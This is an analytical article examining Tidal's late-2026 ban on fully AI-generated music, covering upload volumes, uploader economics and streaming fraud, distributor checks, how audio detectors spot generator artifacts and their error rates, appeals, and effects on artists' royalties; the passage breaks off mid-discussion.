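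Tidal's numbers fit this pattern well. Its implied intake of 186,000 to 198,000 tracks a day is only slightly above Deezer's, as expected when the same distributors supply both. Deezer built its own detector while Tidal uses Ircam Amplify's, so an error specific to Ircam Amplify's software is unlikely to explain Tidal's result. According to Ray's column, Apple Music head Oliver Schusser says more than a third of monthly uploads there are entirely AI-generated.

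Tidal's 43% is still lower than Deezer's share, which reached more than half in July. Tidal's detector may flag tracks less readily, or some people may have stopped sending AI tracks to Tidal because it no longer paid for them.

Deezer has found far more AI tracks in total than Tidal. In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported that Deezer had detected more than 42 million since launching its tool. But that number is a running total that may include tracks no longer on the service. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that Deezer announced in July that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that had gone unplayed for months. Tidal's number, 27 million, covers only what was in its catalogue in November. Adding the two numbers together could also count some tracks twice, because one Suno track sent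 through a distributor can be in both.

The growth began before Deezer's first count. According to Ray, AI tracks rose from less than 1% of Spotify's weekly new releases in January 2024 to 40% by early November 2025. Ray seems to have taken these figures from *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music*, which the column quotes. The study warns that mass production of AI music will pay for itself as generation gets cheaper.

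Generating music with AI is already very cheap. Ray writes that one artist on Spotify uploaded 60,000 tracks, and that generating a track costs less than "$0.02 cents". If that means two cents, all 60,000 cost less than $1,200 to make, and if it means two hundredths of a cent, less than $12.

In September 2026, Suno launched its v6 models, which it developed with the record company Warner Music, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). The launch fell within Tidal's 90-day period, but without daily figures it's impossible to tell whether it increased deliveries. A new model could also temporarily lower the count if the detector could not yet recognize its output.

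If Suno's share of new deliveries is the same as its share of labeled tracks, Tidal receives about 75,000 to 80,000 Suno recordings a day. Suno's total output must be larger, since many people generate songs for fun and never send them to a distributor. Even a small increase in the share they distribute could therefore send thousands more tracks a day to every service.

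## Why did labels and lost royalties not stop the uploads?

Robert Andersen of Tidal explained the ban by saying that labeling AI-generated music and withholding its royalties "wasn't enough to stem the tide", according to Ray's column in Hypebot. Houghton agreed, calling the earlier measures "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound".

Tidal seems to have assumed that people upload AI tracks largely for money, so labeling the tracks and paying no royalties on them would reduce uploads. It had done both since July, but AI tracks still made up 43% of its deliveries in the autumn, so it chose the stronger measure of refusing and deleting them.

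Two of these steps are doubtful. To show that the July measures failed, Tidal would have to compare deliveries before and after, which it hasn't done publicly. A ban doesn't stop people from sending tracks either. Andersen expects Tidal to refuse 80,000 to 85,000 a day, so he must think people will keep sending them. The ban will keep those tracks out of the catalogue, which the June policy never tried to do.

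### No figure from before July

Tidal announced the ban on 24 November, so the 90-day period used for the 43% figure began around 26 August. That was six weeks after Tidal was due to start labeling tracks and, most likely, withholding royalties, so every delivery in the count arrived under that policy.

Without a share from before July to compare it with, the 43% figure can't show whether labels and demonetization reduced the number of AI tracks. If AI tracks were 30% of deliveries in June, they became more common despite the policy. If they were 55%, the policy may have worked rather well. The figure does show that a great many AI tracks were still arriving, which may be all Andersen meant.

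Even an earlier figure wouldn't show whether the policy reduced uploads, because AI deliveries were growing across the industry. A better test would compare Tidal with a similar service that kept paying royalties on AI tracks. Deezer is the closest candidate, and AI tracks passed half of its daily deliveries in July. Tidal receives roughly 106,000 to 113,000 other tracks a day, so an AI share of half would have meant the same number of AI tracks. It received about a quarter fewer. The policy may explain the difference, but the two services use different detectors, and Tidal's AI share may always have been lower than Deezer's.

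AI-generated music's share of uploads to Deezer grew rapidly after the service introduced labels. Fully AI-generated tracks made up about 18% of daily uploads when Deezer began labeling albums that contained them in June 2025 (Deezer, 2025). About five months later, the share had nearly doubled, according to Creative Industries News' *Deezer-commissioned survey shows consumers want AI music tagged*. Deezer withheld payment only for streams it judged fraudulent, so its experience doesn't show how uploaders would respond to Tidal's harsher rule.

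### One fee, many services

Tidal's rule might have had little effect because uploaders pay distributors for access to many services at once. iMusician, for example, advertises plans that reach more than 200 platforms.

*An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) calculates that making and distributing AI-generated songs this way costs about two cents a track. A Suno or Udio subscription at about $100 a year allows roughly 500 songs a month, or 6,000 a year, and DistroKid charges $24.99 a year to distribute them, for a total of $124.99. Customers can choose which services receive their music, but because the fee is flat, they save nothing by leaving Tidal out.

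The table adds invented earnings to those real prices. It assumes that Tidal provides 2% of each uploader's streaming income.

| Invented uploader | Yearly income, all services | Part from Tidal | Profit if Tidal pays | Profit if Tidal doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a few popular tracks | $1,000.00 | $20.00 | $875.01 | $855.01 |
| Barely breaks even | $126.00 | $2.52 | $1.01 | −$1.51 |
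| Has no listeners | $0.00 | $0.00 | −$124.99 | −$124.99 |

Only the uploader who barely breaks even has a new reason to quit. In general, if R is income from all services, T is the part from Tidal and F is the yearly cost, losing Tidal's royalties turns a profit into a loss only when:

F < R < F + T

With these numbers, that means people who earn between $124.99 and about $127.54 a year. People who earn more still make a profit, while people who earn less were already losing money and must have had another reason to upload, even if it was only hope.

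This is an inference from prices, since nobody seems to have asked uploaders how they responded to Tidal's policy. The 2% figure is also a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If Tidal provided 10% of the income, the upper limit would rise only to about $139.

Even if Spotify stopped paying, uploaders would not need to earn much more to make a profit. Wu and colleagues put Spotify's share of the streaming market at 31%. If Spotify provided the same share of an uploader's income, people who earned more than about $181 a year would still profit without it. Production is so cheap that demonetization probably has to cover most of the market before it changes many uploaders' decisions. Tidal alone is too small to be a good test of whether demonetization slows AI uploads, which is how The Next Web had described its policy.

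For the same reason, Andersen's remark is weak evidence against demonetization in general. Ray argues in a column that the only solution is to remove AI tracks or exclude them from the royalty pool. Tidal had been trying exclusion for four months when Andersen called it inadequate. Ray could fairly reply that Spotify and Apple Music had not done the same.

### Paying for thousands of tracks with one hit

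Most AI tracks earn nothing, even on services that pay royalties for AI music. Using play counts and Spotify's published payouts, Wu and colleagues estimated that AI tracks earned about $13.4 million on Spotify between January and May 2026, or 0.3% of all royalties. Nearly 93% of the tracks had too few plays to be paid. Among the rest, about three-quarters earned less than $10 each, and only 1,632 earned more than $1,000.

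However, an uploader with 6,000 tracks needs only one hit to cover the $124.99 it cost to make and distribute them all. The study defines a hit as a track played at least 6,000 times a month, which it estimates is worth about $200 a year.

Few people who release AI music in bulk seem to make money from it. The study found 9,891 AI artists who released at least 30 tracks a month, and the large majority had no revenue in January 2026. In the latest month for which the study counted hits, 254 of these high-volume artists produced 1,772 hits, while 2,196 other AI artists produced 6,703. Releasing more music didn't reliably bring in more money, and some of the highest earners released only 30 to 50 tracks a month.

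Most mass uploaders lose about a hundred dollars, but a few earn enough to encourage the others. Tidal's refusal to pay royalties slightly reduces what they could earn, but uploading still costs the same.

### Fake listeners

Some uploaders commit streaming fraud by setting up listener accounts and running bots that play their tracks around the clock. These plays can earn royalties because a royalty pool divides money by streams, whether a person or a program played them.

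The fraudster needs a lot of music, because millions of plays on one unknown song would be easy to notice. The same plays spread across many songs look like ordinary, modest listening. A billion plays divided among 200,000 tracks is 5,000 each. Before generators such as Suno existed, finding that many tracks was hard.

Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, ran the best-known scheme of this kind. The paper *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (2025) cites the US Justice Department's 2024 announcement of the charges, in which prosecutors alleged that he had collected more than $10 million by uploading hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and having bots play each one a relatively small number of times. According to One More Shot's *AI Slop Now Floods Half of All Music Uploads*, Smith pleaded guilty to wire fraud on 19 March 2026 and faced up to five years in prison.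 Prosecutors then put the proceeds at $8 million, from billions of fake plays.

Deezer said in January 2026 that generating fake streams remained the main reason for uploading AI-generated music, according to We Rave You's *Deezer to demonetize 85% AI-generated streams* (2026).

Deezer judged up to 85% of streams of AI-generated music in 2025 to be fraudulent, but that doesn't prove its claim about motives, because the figure measures streams rather than uploaders. One operation on Smith's scale can produce more plays than thousands of hobbyists, so a small minority of uploaders could account for nearly all the fraud. Deezer may have other evidence about who is behind the tracks, such as patterns in the accounts that play them.

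Bots apparently weren't playing most of the AI tracks on Tidal, since 96% of the tracks it had labeled had no streams in three months. The bots may have left when Tidal stopped paying royalties on AI tracks, which would mean that demonetization deterred fraud as intended, or they may never have used Tidal much. Tidal hasn't released play counts from before July, which would help show which explanation is right.

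A fraudster could stop running bots on Tidal and still send tracks there. Bots need listener accounts, which cost money because Tidal has no free tier, so it makes sense to abandon them once the royalties end. Sending the tracks to Tidal as well as to other services costs nothing extra. Tidal could therefore end up storing tracks used for fraud on other services.

### People who weren't expecting to be paid

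Withholding royalties can't discourage someone who never expected any money. A person might upload a song they made for a friend's wedding so the guests can play it on whichever service they use, or might enjoy having an artist page.

Human musicians also release a great deal of music that earns nothing. Spotify pays no royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays, and Wu and colleagues found that 67.5% of human-made tracks on the service were below that level in the first five months of 2026. Many of their makers presumably hoped for more, but years of earning little or nothing haven't stopped people from releasing music, and there is no obvious reason why AI should change that.

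Some people who make AI music also take it seriously as art. The Zinstrel reader who builds tracks out of many AI-generated fragments objected that blocking payments from fans "disrespects a new generation of artists". That reader cared about recognition as well as money, and a release on the main streaming services may help with both. Zinstrel lists other sources of support, including grants from Suno's Spark program and a tip jar on Souna, a streaming service for AI music. A musician might want a presence on Tidal to look established when applying for a grant, even if Tidal pays nothing.

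Uploaders who release music at an ordinary pace may account for a large part of the total. In the Spotify data, only 2.7% of AI artists released 30 or more tracks a month. In October 2025, this group began releasing more tracks than all other AI artists combined, but the others still released a substantial share. If the AI tracks delivered to Tidal are split about evenly between the two groups, around 40,000 a day come from artists who release fewer than 30 tracks a month.

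That number is probably too high as a measure of hobby music. One person can release tracks under dozens of invented names, and each looks like a separate artist with a modest output. The researchers also chose the threshold of 30 themselves, and someone who releases 25 AI tracks a month isn't necessarily a hobbyist.

### What distributors were letting through

Distributors could have stopped AI tracks before delivery, but under its June policy, Tidal only expected them to identify the tracks. A distributor could have followed the policy and still delivered every AI track its customers submitted, so the 43% figure is not evidence that distributors ignored Tidal.

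There is better evidence that the distributors' checks were poor. In November and December 2025, Wu and colleagues submitted 88 fully AI-generated songs to 11 distributors, eight to each. They made the songs with Suno, Udio and two open-source generators. Five of the distributors had rules against AI music, but four of those five approved all eight songs. One of the four was CD Baby, which said people reviewed every submission.

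Only two distributors rejected any songs, and neither gave AI as the reason. Horus Music rejected seven, and RouteNote, which allowed AI music, rejected all eight. Amuse and Landr recognized some of the songs as AI-generated but approved them, as their rules permitted. Tidal accepted all 73 songs that the distributors approved.

The experiment shows that someone could easily release a few AI tracks in late 2025. It is weaker evidence about mass uploading, because the researchers submitted at most two songs a day to each distributor to avoid triggering frequency limits. It also came before the main changes of 2026.

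On 30 April, Believe, the French company that owns TuneCore, described a much stricter system to Music Business Worldwide. The company claims its software is "99% reliable" at identifying which AI model produced a track (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Believe, TuneCore, and Spotify crack down on unlicensed AI music in 2026*). If the model belongs to a generator without licenses from rightsholders, Believe and TuneCore block the track automatically. Suno tops Believe's list of what it calls "pirate studios".

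TuneCore had approved all eight of the researchers' songs a few months earlier, so this is a big change if the software works as described. The 99% is Believe's own figure, and Wieduwilt doesn't mention an outside test of it.

Believe's rule depends on whether the generator is licensed, while Tidal's depends on whether AI made the whole recording. Udio has a license agreement with Believe, so TuneCore could accept a fully AI-generated Udio track that Tidal would refuse. Suno's position may also change. Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, thought Suno was unlikely to get a license "at least for the models they've already trained on", which leaves open how Believe will treat Suno's newer v6 models, developed with Warner Music.

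Suno tracks continued to reach Tidal in huge numbers after April, and they make up 94% of the AI tracks it has labeled. Some may have slipped past Believe's software, but a blocked customer can also switch distributors. TuneCore charges $22.99 a year in the study's price list. Among distributors that allow AI music, DistroKid costs two dollars more and Ditto costs four dollars less. CD Baby and Horus Music dropped their rules against AI music after the experiment, so uploaders gained options even as they lost TuneCore.

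DistroKid seems to be the most popular distributor for AI-created releases. Wieduwilt, citing the *AI Music Intelligence Report* from the Sonic Intelligence Academy, says it ranked first in the first quarter of 2026 but gives no percentage. It's also unclear what the ranking counts. Wieduwilt says the same report found that Suno made 90% of commercially released AI tracks, but Zinstrel describes what looks like the same number as the share of serious, charted AI music creators who use Suno. If Zinstrel is right, the distributor ranking may also be about those creators, who may differ from the people uploading in bulk.

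DistroKid has rejected some uploads. Wieduwilt describes members of a large Facebook group for Suno users complaining of mass rejections and of accounts flagged for artificial streaming, copyright violations and other fraud. One had waited three weeks for a decision on some deep house instrumentals and received no useful explanation. Customer complaints don't show how much DistroKid blocks, but the stated grounds suggest that it was looking for fraud and infringement more than for AI itself.

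### Making mass uploading expensive

Distributors could discourage bulk releases by charging per track, without having to detect AI. The 6,000 tracks in the earlier example cost $24.99 to distribute through DistroKid, but would cost $59,940 through CD Baby, which charges $9.99 a track. A musician who releases ten songs a year would pay CD Baby $99.90, which is considerably more than DistroKid's fee but perhaps still affordable.

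Wu and colleagues suggest several gentler versions, such as charging more per track only to customers who upload a lot, or limiting how many tracks each musician can release in a given period. They also propose checking customers' identities. Only three of the 18 distributors they considered ran such checks, and many people who mass-produce AI music said on Reddit that they avoided those three because they feared copyright claims or legal trouble. An identity check would make it harder to get around a limit by opening more accounts, but it wouldn't stop a hobbyist who is happy to give a real name.

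A distributor that charges a flat fee wouldn't lose much money by limiting its heaviest users. Someone who uploads 6,000 tracks pays the same $24.99 as someone who uploads ten, and probably causes more work. The distributor would lose more by refusing all AI music, because that would also drive away the many customers who release a few AI tracks each. This may explain why several distributors allow AI music while acting against fraud.

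Services and distributors have each asked the other to do more. In April, Ladegaillerie said he didn't understand why streaming services weren't blocking tracks that created legal risks, annoyed listeners and enabled fraud. Two months later, Tidal told distributors to identify AI music before delivering it. Nathalie Birocheau runs Ircam Amplify, which supplies Tidal's detector, and suggests that distributors check tracks with the same software before sending them. Her company would profit, but distributors would also learn in advance which tracks Tidal was likely to refuse.

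A distributor that knows a service doesn't accept AI-generated music can leave that service off the delivery list instead of turning the customer away. Landr recognized six of the researchers' eight songs as AI-generated and didn't send those six to Deezer, because it mistakenly believed Deezer didn't accept such music. It sent them to the other services as usual. Distributors could now treat Tidal the same way, and Tidal would then receive fewer AI tracks even if people uploaded as many as before.

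## What does the ban cover, and can Tidal identify the tracks reliably?

From 9 December, Tidal will delete every track in its catalogue that it judges fully AI-generated, and distributors may no longer deliver new ones. Houghton reports that Tidal will reject delivered tracks labeled in their metadata as made solely with AI tools, and will also analyze the audio.

Andersen expects AI music to be gone from the service by the new year, according to Giella. Tidal would have to remove about 1.26 million tracks a day to delete all 29 million between 9 and 31 December. It has already labeled about 27 million of them, so it can use its existing labels to find most of the tracks.

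People can't check that many decisions. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each track, Tidal would need about 1,300 reviewers working eight hours every day until the end of the month. Nearly all deletions will therefore happen because software flagged the track or a distributor declared it AI-generated.

Checking metadata is the easier method. GeekRadar points out that Tidal can do this at delivery, before analyzing the sound. But it works only if someone admits that the track is fully AI-generated, and the ban discourages that admission. Under the June policy, an uploader who disclosed this lost Tidal's royalties but kept a place in the catalogue. Now the uploader loses both, so Tidal will probably have to catch most of these tracks with its detector.

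The rule against distributors delivering AI tracks has a similar weakness, because a distributor that relies on its customers' word can break it unknowingly. News reports of the announcement mention no penalty for distributors that keep breaking the rule, though Tidal could presumably refuse to work with the worst of them.

### What counts as fully AI-generated

Tidal still accepts AI-assisted tracks and AI-generated compositions, according to Houghton. The ban uses the same definition as Tidal's August help page, so that page is probably still a good guide to borderline cases.

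Houghton describes the result as a "bright line" between fully synthetic music and human-led production, but a track can be permitted even if no person led its production. Under the definition Tidal gave 404 Media in June, a single recorded handclap could be enough to exempt a Suno song from the ban.

A recording is harder to classify when a person wrote the lyrics and Suno sang them. It seems to meet Tidal's definition, but Boles describes AI-assisted tracks as those where a human artist still "writes, performs or produces", which would include writing lyrics.

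The detector will probably flag the lyricist's track anyway, because it analyzes audio, which doesn't show who wrote the words. Someone who spent a month on a lyric can end up with a recording that the software can't distinguish from one made by typing "sad country song."

In voice conversion, a singer records a complete performance, and software replaces the sound of their voice with another while keeping the melody, timing and phrasing. If the backing track is also AI-generated, every sound in the finished recording may come from a generator, although a person performed the vocal. Tidal's definition doesn't settle whether that performance counts as a human component.

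If Tidal keeps its promise to act later against "substantially" AI-generated music, it will have to judge how much a person contributed to a track, not just whether anyone did.

### Australia's stricter definition

The Australian recording industry association, ARIA, has already had to answer that question for its music charts. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 August that ARIA would bar wholly AI-generated tracks starting the following Monday. At the time, an Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", made with AI-generated vocals and drums, was in its sixteenth week in the Australian top 20, having peaked at number two in May.

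ARIA defines AI-generated tracks much more broadly than Tidal does. Its definition covers recordings in which AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion" of the creative elements. An AI lead vocal or a key AI instrumental performance is enough. A track counts as AI-assisted only if people performed the lead vocal and the main instruments.

The table applies both definitions to some common cases.

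| Recording | Tidal's rule | ARIA's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Suno song made from a prompt | Banned | AI-generated |
| A person's lyrics, with all the sound from Suno | Probably banned | AI-generated |
| Suno song with one real instrument in the background | Allowed | AI-generated |
| Human band with an AI lead vocal | Allowed | AI-generated |
| Human singer with AI playing the main instruments | Allowed | AI-generated |
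| Human singer and band with AI backing vocals | Allowed | AI-assisted |
| Human singer and band performing a chatbot's song | Allowed | Probably AI-assisted |

Whether the "Like a Prayer" cover is allowed depends on the wording of each rule. Tidal's rule allows it if people made any of the parts other than the vocals and drums. Under ARIA's definition, the cover is AI-generated if the AI voice is the lead vocal. But Fortune described the chart rule as covering "wholly" AI-generated tracks, which would seem to leave the cover eligible for the charts. ARIA would have to apply its own broader definition to exclude it.

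ARIA also considers which generator a musician used. PBS reported that music must come from legal AI services to qualify for the charts, because some tracks on streaming services had apparently come from tools trained on artists' work without permission. Tidal has no such condition. It would ban a fully AI-generated track even if the generator was licensed, but it would allow a singer to use an unlicensed generator for the backing track, which could make the song ineligible for ARIA's charts.

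PBS also reported that IFPI, the international record industry federation, released principles in July saying a track must be "substantially human made" to chart. That standard requires much more than one human component.

A chart can enforce a stricter rule because only a small number of recordings compete for places on it, and ARIA can ask a record company who sang on each. Tidal receives roughly 190,000 tracks a day and has to decide mainly from the audio, so it would find it much harder to determine, for example, whether AI played the "primary" instruments.

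The difference between the two definitions could also make the metadata misleading. A distributor using ARIA's categories could honestly mark a human band's song as AI-generated because the lead vocal is synthetic. Tidal would be wrong to reject the song on that basis, since it bans only tracks made solely with AI. Tidal couldn't identify entirely synthetic tracks from the two labels that trade bodies proposed in July, "AI Generated" and "AI Assisted". It would need a more detailed declaration or would have to check the audio as well.

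### How software recognizes generated audio

A detector can look for traces that the generator leaves in the sound, so it doesn't need to judge whether a song is dull or its lyrics are clichéd.

Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples. A CD-quality recording has 44,100 of them per second for each channel. A typical music generator works with a much shorter, compressed version of the song, then uses a decoder to expand it into full audio. Many decoders do this with deconvolution layers, which multiply each incoming number by a set of learned weights to produce several outgoing ones.

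A very simple layer shows why this leaves a trace. Suppose the layer doubles the length of a signal using two weights, *a* and *b*. If the incoming signal is a steady series of ones, the output is:

a, b, a, b, a, b …

When the weights are equal, the output is steady too. When they differ, it alternates around its average:

average = (a + b) ÷ 2

size of the ripple = |a − b| ÷ 2

With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the output averages 0.5, with a ripple of 0.01. The incoming signal had no ripple, so the layer created it. A Fourier transform, which measures how strong a sound is at each frequency, shows the ripple as a narrow peak, though listeners may not hear anything odd.

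The peaks appear at predictable places. If a layer lengthens the signal by a factor of *s* and its output has *f* samples per second, they can occur at multiples of:

f ÷ s

For a layer that lengthens a signal eightfold and produces 44,100 samples per second, that means 5,512.5 Hz, 11,025 Hz and so on. Real decoders stack several layers, so their patterns are more complicated, but the principle is the same.

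*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, a 2025 paper by Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer, proves that deconvolution layers produce these peaks systematically. The peaks come from the model's design, not from the songs used to train it. The researchers tested the theory on open-source generators and on Suno and Udio. A simple detector that looked for the peaks was more than 99% accurate in several tests, about the same as far more complex detectors.

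Software can detect an AI-generated song even when it sounds entirely convincing, because better melodies or more natural singing don't remove the peaks. Different generator designs also leave different patterns, which suggests how a detector can attribute a track to a particular generator. Tidal traces 94% of its labeled tracks to Suno.

A second Deezer paper from 2025, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, shows how easily high accuracy can mislead. Afchar and colleagues passed real recordings through autoencoders, models that compress audio and then reconstruct it, and trained a detector to tell the originals from the reconstructions. Both groups contained the same songs, so the detector couldn't rely on differences such as genre. It had to find traces of the reconstruction, and it was 99.8% accurate.

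The researchers then altered the audio in ordinary ways, and some changes, such as shifting the pitch, made the detector much less reliable. Shifting the pitch also moves the peaks, which helps explain the drop. Raising a recording by one semitone multiplies every frequency by about 1.06, so a peak at 5,512.5 Hz moves to about 5,840 Hz. A detector trained to find the peak at the original frequency may miss it at the new one. Developers can train a detector on altered recordings, but they have to anticipate the alterations.

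The detector also performed poorly on generators missing from its training data. A detector can do very well on one family of models and fail on another, which matters to Tidal because Suno makes nearly all of the AI tracks it receives. If a future version of Suno left traces that Tidal's detector missed completely, and the supplier needed two weeks to update it, more than a million Suno tracks could get through at the present rate. Tidal could find them later by rescanning its catalogue.

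These experiments tested Deezer's detectors, not the one Tidal uses, which may also look for other traces. But any detector has to handle altered audio and new generators, and its accuracy on a fixed set of test recordings is weak evidence of how well it handles either.

A trace can show that a recording contains AI-generated audio, but to apply its rule, Tidal must also establish that the recording contains nothing else. If a singer records a vocal over a Suno backing track, the finished mix may still contain the backing track's peaks. If the detector doesn't identify the voice as human, it will mark a permitted track as fully AI-generated.

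One approach would be to split the song into vocals and instruments and test each part. But some stem separation software also uses deconvolution layers, and could add traces of its own. It could also leave these traces when a musician uses it to recover a voice from an old tape, a use of AI that Tidal explicitly allows.

### Ircam Amplify's error rates

According to Houghton, Ircam Amplify claims the detector it supplies to Tidal can recognize music from all major and emerging generators, including Suno, Udio, Sonauto and ElevenLabs, with 99% accuracy and fewer than 0.02% false positives.

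Boles points out that the false positive rate is the supplier's claim, not an audited result. Aubard (2026) notes in *Tidal serre la vis* that Tidal's announcement gives neither its method of calculation nor the thresholds it uses.

Detectors usually produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a track counts as AI-generated. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human-made tracks but lets more AI tracks through. Nathalie Birocheau of Ircam Amplify told Houghton that a detection company should be "clear about where the evidence is inconclusive". Tidal hasn't explained how it will handle inconclusive results.

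If the company's numbers hold up on Tidal's deliveries, very few human-made tracks will be refused by mistake. Boles sets the 0.02% against the 80,000 or more AI tracks that arrive each day, but false positives come from the other deliveries, of which there are about 106,000 to 113,000:

106,000 × 0.0002 ≈ 21 tracks a day

113,000 × 0.0002 ≈ 23 tracks a day

That is at most about 8,000 a year. Only about one in every 3,800 refusals would be a mistake.

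The existing catalogue is a bigger concern because it contains so much more human-made music. If Tidal has about 400 million tracks without an AI label, the same error rate gives:

400,000,000 × 0.0002 = 80,000 tracks

These mistakes would make up about one in 340 of the 27 million tracks already labeled. Fewer recordings would be affected if the catalogue counts the same recording several times, or if its true size is closer to the 180 million songs that Tidal advertised in 2025.

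The share of refusals that are wrong depends on how much AI music is delivered as well as on the detector's accuracy. If the ban works and deliveries of AI tracks fall to 1,000 a day, the detector would still wrongly flag 21 to 23 human-made tracks a day. About one refusal in 45 would then be wrong, even with no change in the detector's accuracy.

Nobody outside the company has confirmed the 0.02% rate, so the table also shows what happens if the real rate is higher. The second and third rates are invented.

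| Human-made tracks wrongly flagged | Wrongly refused each day | Wrongly labeled in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02%, Ircam Amplify's upper limit | 21 to 23 | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 106 to 113 | 400,000 |
| 1% | 1,060 to 1,130 | 4 million |

Even a detector that correctly identifies 99% of human-made tracks would be unacceptable, because about 15% of the tracks Tidal is about to delete would be human-made.

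Tidal could check the false-positive rate without revealing how the detector works. Recordings it received before Suno and similar generators existed are almost certainly not AI-generated, so nearly every one the detector flags is a mistake. Tidal has apparently scanned its back catalogue already and could publish the number flagged. This test would slightly understate the false-positive rate for newer music, because older recordings contain fewer traces of modern AI tools for mixing and restoration.

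The detector may make most of its mistakes on AI-assisted tracks, and it is unclear whether the company's 0.02% error rate includes them. If 10% of the tracks Tidal should accept contain some AI-generated audio, and the detector wrongly treats 1% of those as fully generated, Tidal would wrongly refuse more than 100 tracks a day. That is about five times as many as the company's rate implies for human-made music. The 10% and 1% are both guesses.

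The 99% figure is also ambiguous. If it means that the detector catches 99% of AI tracks, it misses about 800 to 850 a day, or around 300,000 a year. But accuracy often means the share of all decisions that are correct. On a test with equal numbers of human-made and AI tracks, a detector with almost no false positives could reach 99% overall while missing nearly 2% of the AI tracks. At that rate, it would miss about 1,600 to 1,700 a day.

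Either number would be a big improvement on 80,000. Missed tracks are also easier to correct, because Tidal can delete them once its detector improves.

### When Tidal gets it wrong

Under the June policy, a musician whose song was wrongly labeled as AI-generated already lost its Tidal royalties, but fans could still find and play the song unless they had blocked AI music. Under the ban, Tidal deletes the song, so the musician loses those listeners too. GeekRadar observes that a musician who sends fans a link to a new single may find that the recording is gone.

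Mistakes do more harm to new releases under the ban. Tidal can pay back missing royalties after correcting a wrong label, but if it wrongly refuses a single and restores it two weeks later, the musician has still missed release day and any publicity planned around it. Musicians with older tracks also had a chance to notice the AI label before 9 December and complain, whereas a new track refused at delivery never gets a label.

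Listeners are also less likely to notice a mistaken removal than a mistaken label. A fan who saw an AI label beside a band they had watched on stage would know that something was wrong, but a song can disappear for many other reasons, such as an expired license or a dispute with a distributor.

Reports differ on whether musicians can appeal. Boles found no appeals process in other outlets' coverage and wanted Tidal to publish one before the ban began. Aubard notes that the announcement gave no procedure for disputes. But GeekRadar reported on 25 November that, according to Tidal's support guide, artists could still challenge a wrong flag through the form Tidal introduced in the summer. The form therefore seems to have remained available after the announcement.

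However, the form was designed for disputing AI labels. In the August version, a musician had to choose the option "This track was wrongly tagged as AI", which doesn't quite describe a track that Tidal refused before it had a tag. Distributors deliver most of the music, so they may hear of a refusal first, and the musician may have to wait for them to pass it on. If the problem is a mistaken declaration in the metadata, the distributor also has to correct it.

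AI-assisted musicians have less protection. GeekRadar says the appeal is open to artists who made a recording without AI, so the condition from August apparently still applies. Under the ban, that condition could keep a permitted recording off the service, with no obvious way for the artist to get it reinstated. Tidal could fix this by basing appeals on whether the recording is wholly AI-generated, which is the test in its own rule.

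Resubmitting the same file probably won't help, because the same software is likely to give the same result. Aubard expects musicians' ability to document how they made a track to become more important, but a detector that analyzes only the finished audio can't use that evidence.

Before deleting the labeled tracks, Tidal could also have people review a small part of the list, the roughly 1.1 million tracks that had at least one stream in the last three months. A mistake there would affect music that somebody is playing. At 30 seconds per track, about 50 reviewers could check them all between 9 and 31 December. They couldn't judge by listening alone, but they could look for signs of a human artist, such as concert dates or releases from before AI generators existed, and set aside doubtful cases until the artist had a chance to reply.

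## Does removal protect artists and authenticity better than labels did?

Tidal presented the ban as a way to get musicians paid more. "Everything in this update comes back to that," it said in the statement Giella quotes. It also said musicians' work shouldn't be "buried under tracks no one asked for" or copied by impostors, and that it wanted to protect their "authenticity" and give listeners a great experience. Tidal had pursued much the same aims with labels and demonetization, so the ban's value depends on how much deletion adds to those measures.

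### Artists' pay

Deleting the AI tracks Tidal had already identified doesn't free up any royalties, because those tracks had earned nothing since the summer. Landymore is wrong that the tracks would have reduced musicians' revenue if Tidal hadn't removed them.

The ban relies on the same detector as the June policy, so an AI track that evades it will still earn royalties and stay in the catalogue. Distributors may stop a few of these tracks now that Tidal forbids them to deliver any. But some uploaders who didn't care about money had no reason to disguise a track while Tidal hosted it anyway. If they now add a little real guitar to keep it on the service, it will also become eligible for royalties.

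Tidal complains that AI music diverts streams as well as money. If subscribers who played AI tracks switch to human musicians after the ban, those musicians will gain listeners, but as a group they probably won't gain money. Tidal had most likely already been dividing the whole royalty pool among non-AI tracks, and the size of the pool depends on subscription revenue, not on how much people listen.

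The table again uses the invented service, which has a pool of $1,000,000 and 100 million streams, one million of them from AI tracks. After the ban, subscribers replace those million streams with human-made music.

| Invented case | Musician's streams | Streams sharing the pool | Musician receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban, no pay for AI tracks | 100,000 | 99 million | $1,010.10 |
| After the ban, no new plays | 100,000 | 100 million | $1,000.00 |
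| After the ban, a proportional share of the new plays | 101,010 | 100 million | $1,010.10 |
| After the ban, 10,000 new plays | 110,000 | 100 million | $1,100.00 |

Human-made tracks receive $1,000,000 in total both before and after the ban, so a musician who attracts an unusually large share of the redirected listening gains at other musicians' expense. If Tidal had kept the AI tracks' share, human musicians would have divided $990,000 before the ban, and the ban would add $10,000.

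To raise artists' pay overall, the ban would have to attract subscribers or keep existing ones. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) warns that royalty pools may shrink if people encounter only labeled AI music on streaming services, because participants in one experiment would pay less for songs they knew were AI-generated. Tidal is far from that point, because people made most of its catalogue and a setting already let subscribers block the rest.

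### Finding human-made music

If 96% of the labeled tracks went three months without a play, it's hard to see how they buried human musicians, since a track that nobody plays takes no listening time from them. Tidal seems to have expected this objection. In a passage Landymore quotes, it conceded that "not all songs catch on immediately" and that artists need time to build an audience. But it argued that at this scale, the artists its subscribers want to discover "get buried".

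An unplayed track can still clutter search results and artists' pages, as GeekRadar points out, though it gives no data on how often this happens. AI tracks could also crowd lists of new releases. Suppose such a list picked tracks at random from everything delivered. With AI tracks making up 43% of deliveries, removing them would make each remaining track more likely to appear by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.43) ≈ 1.75

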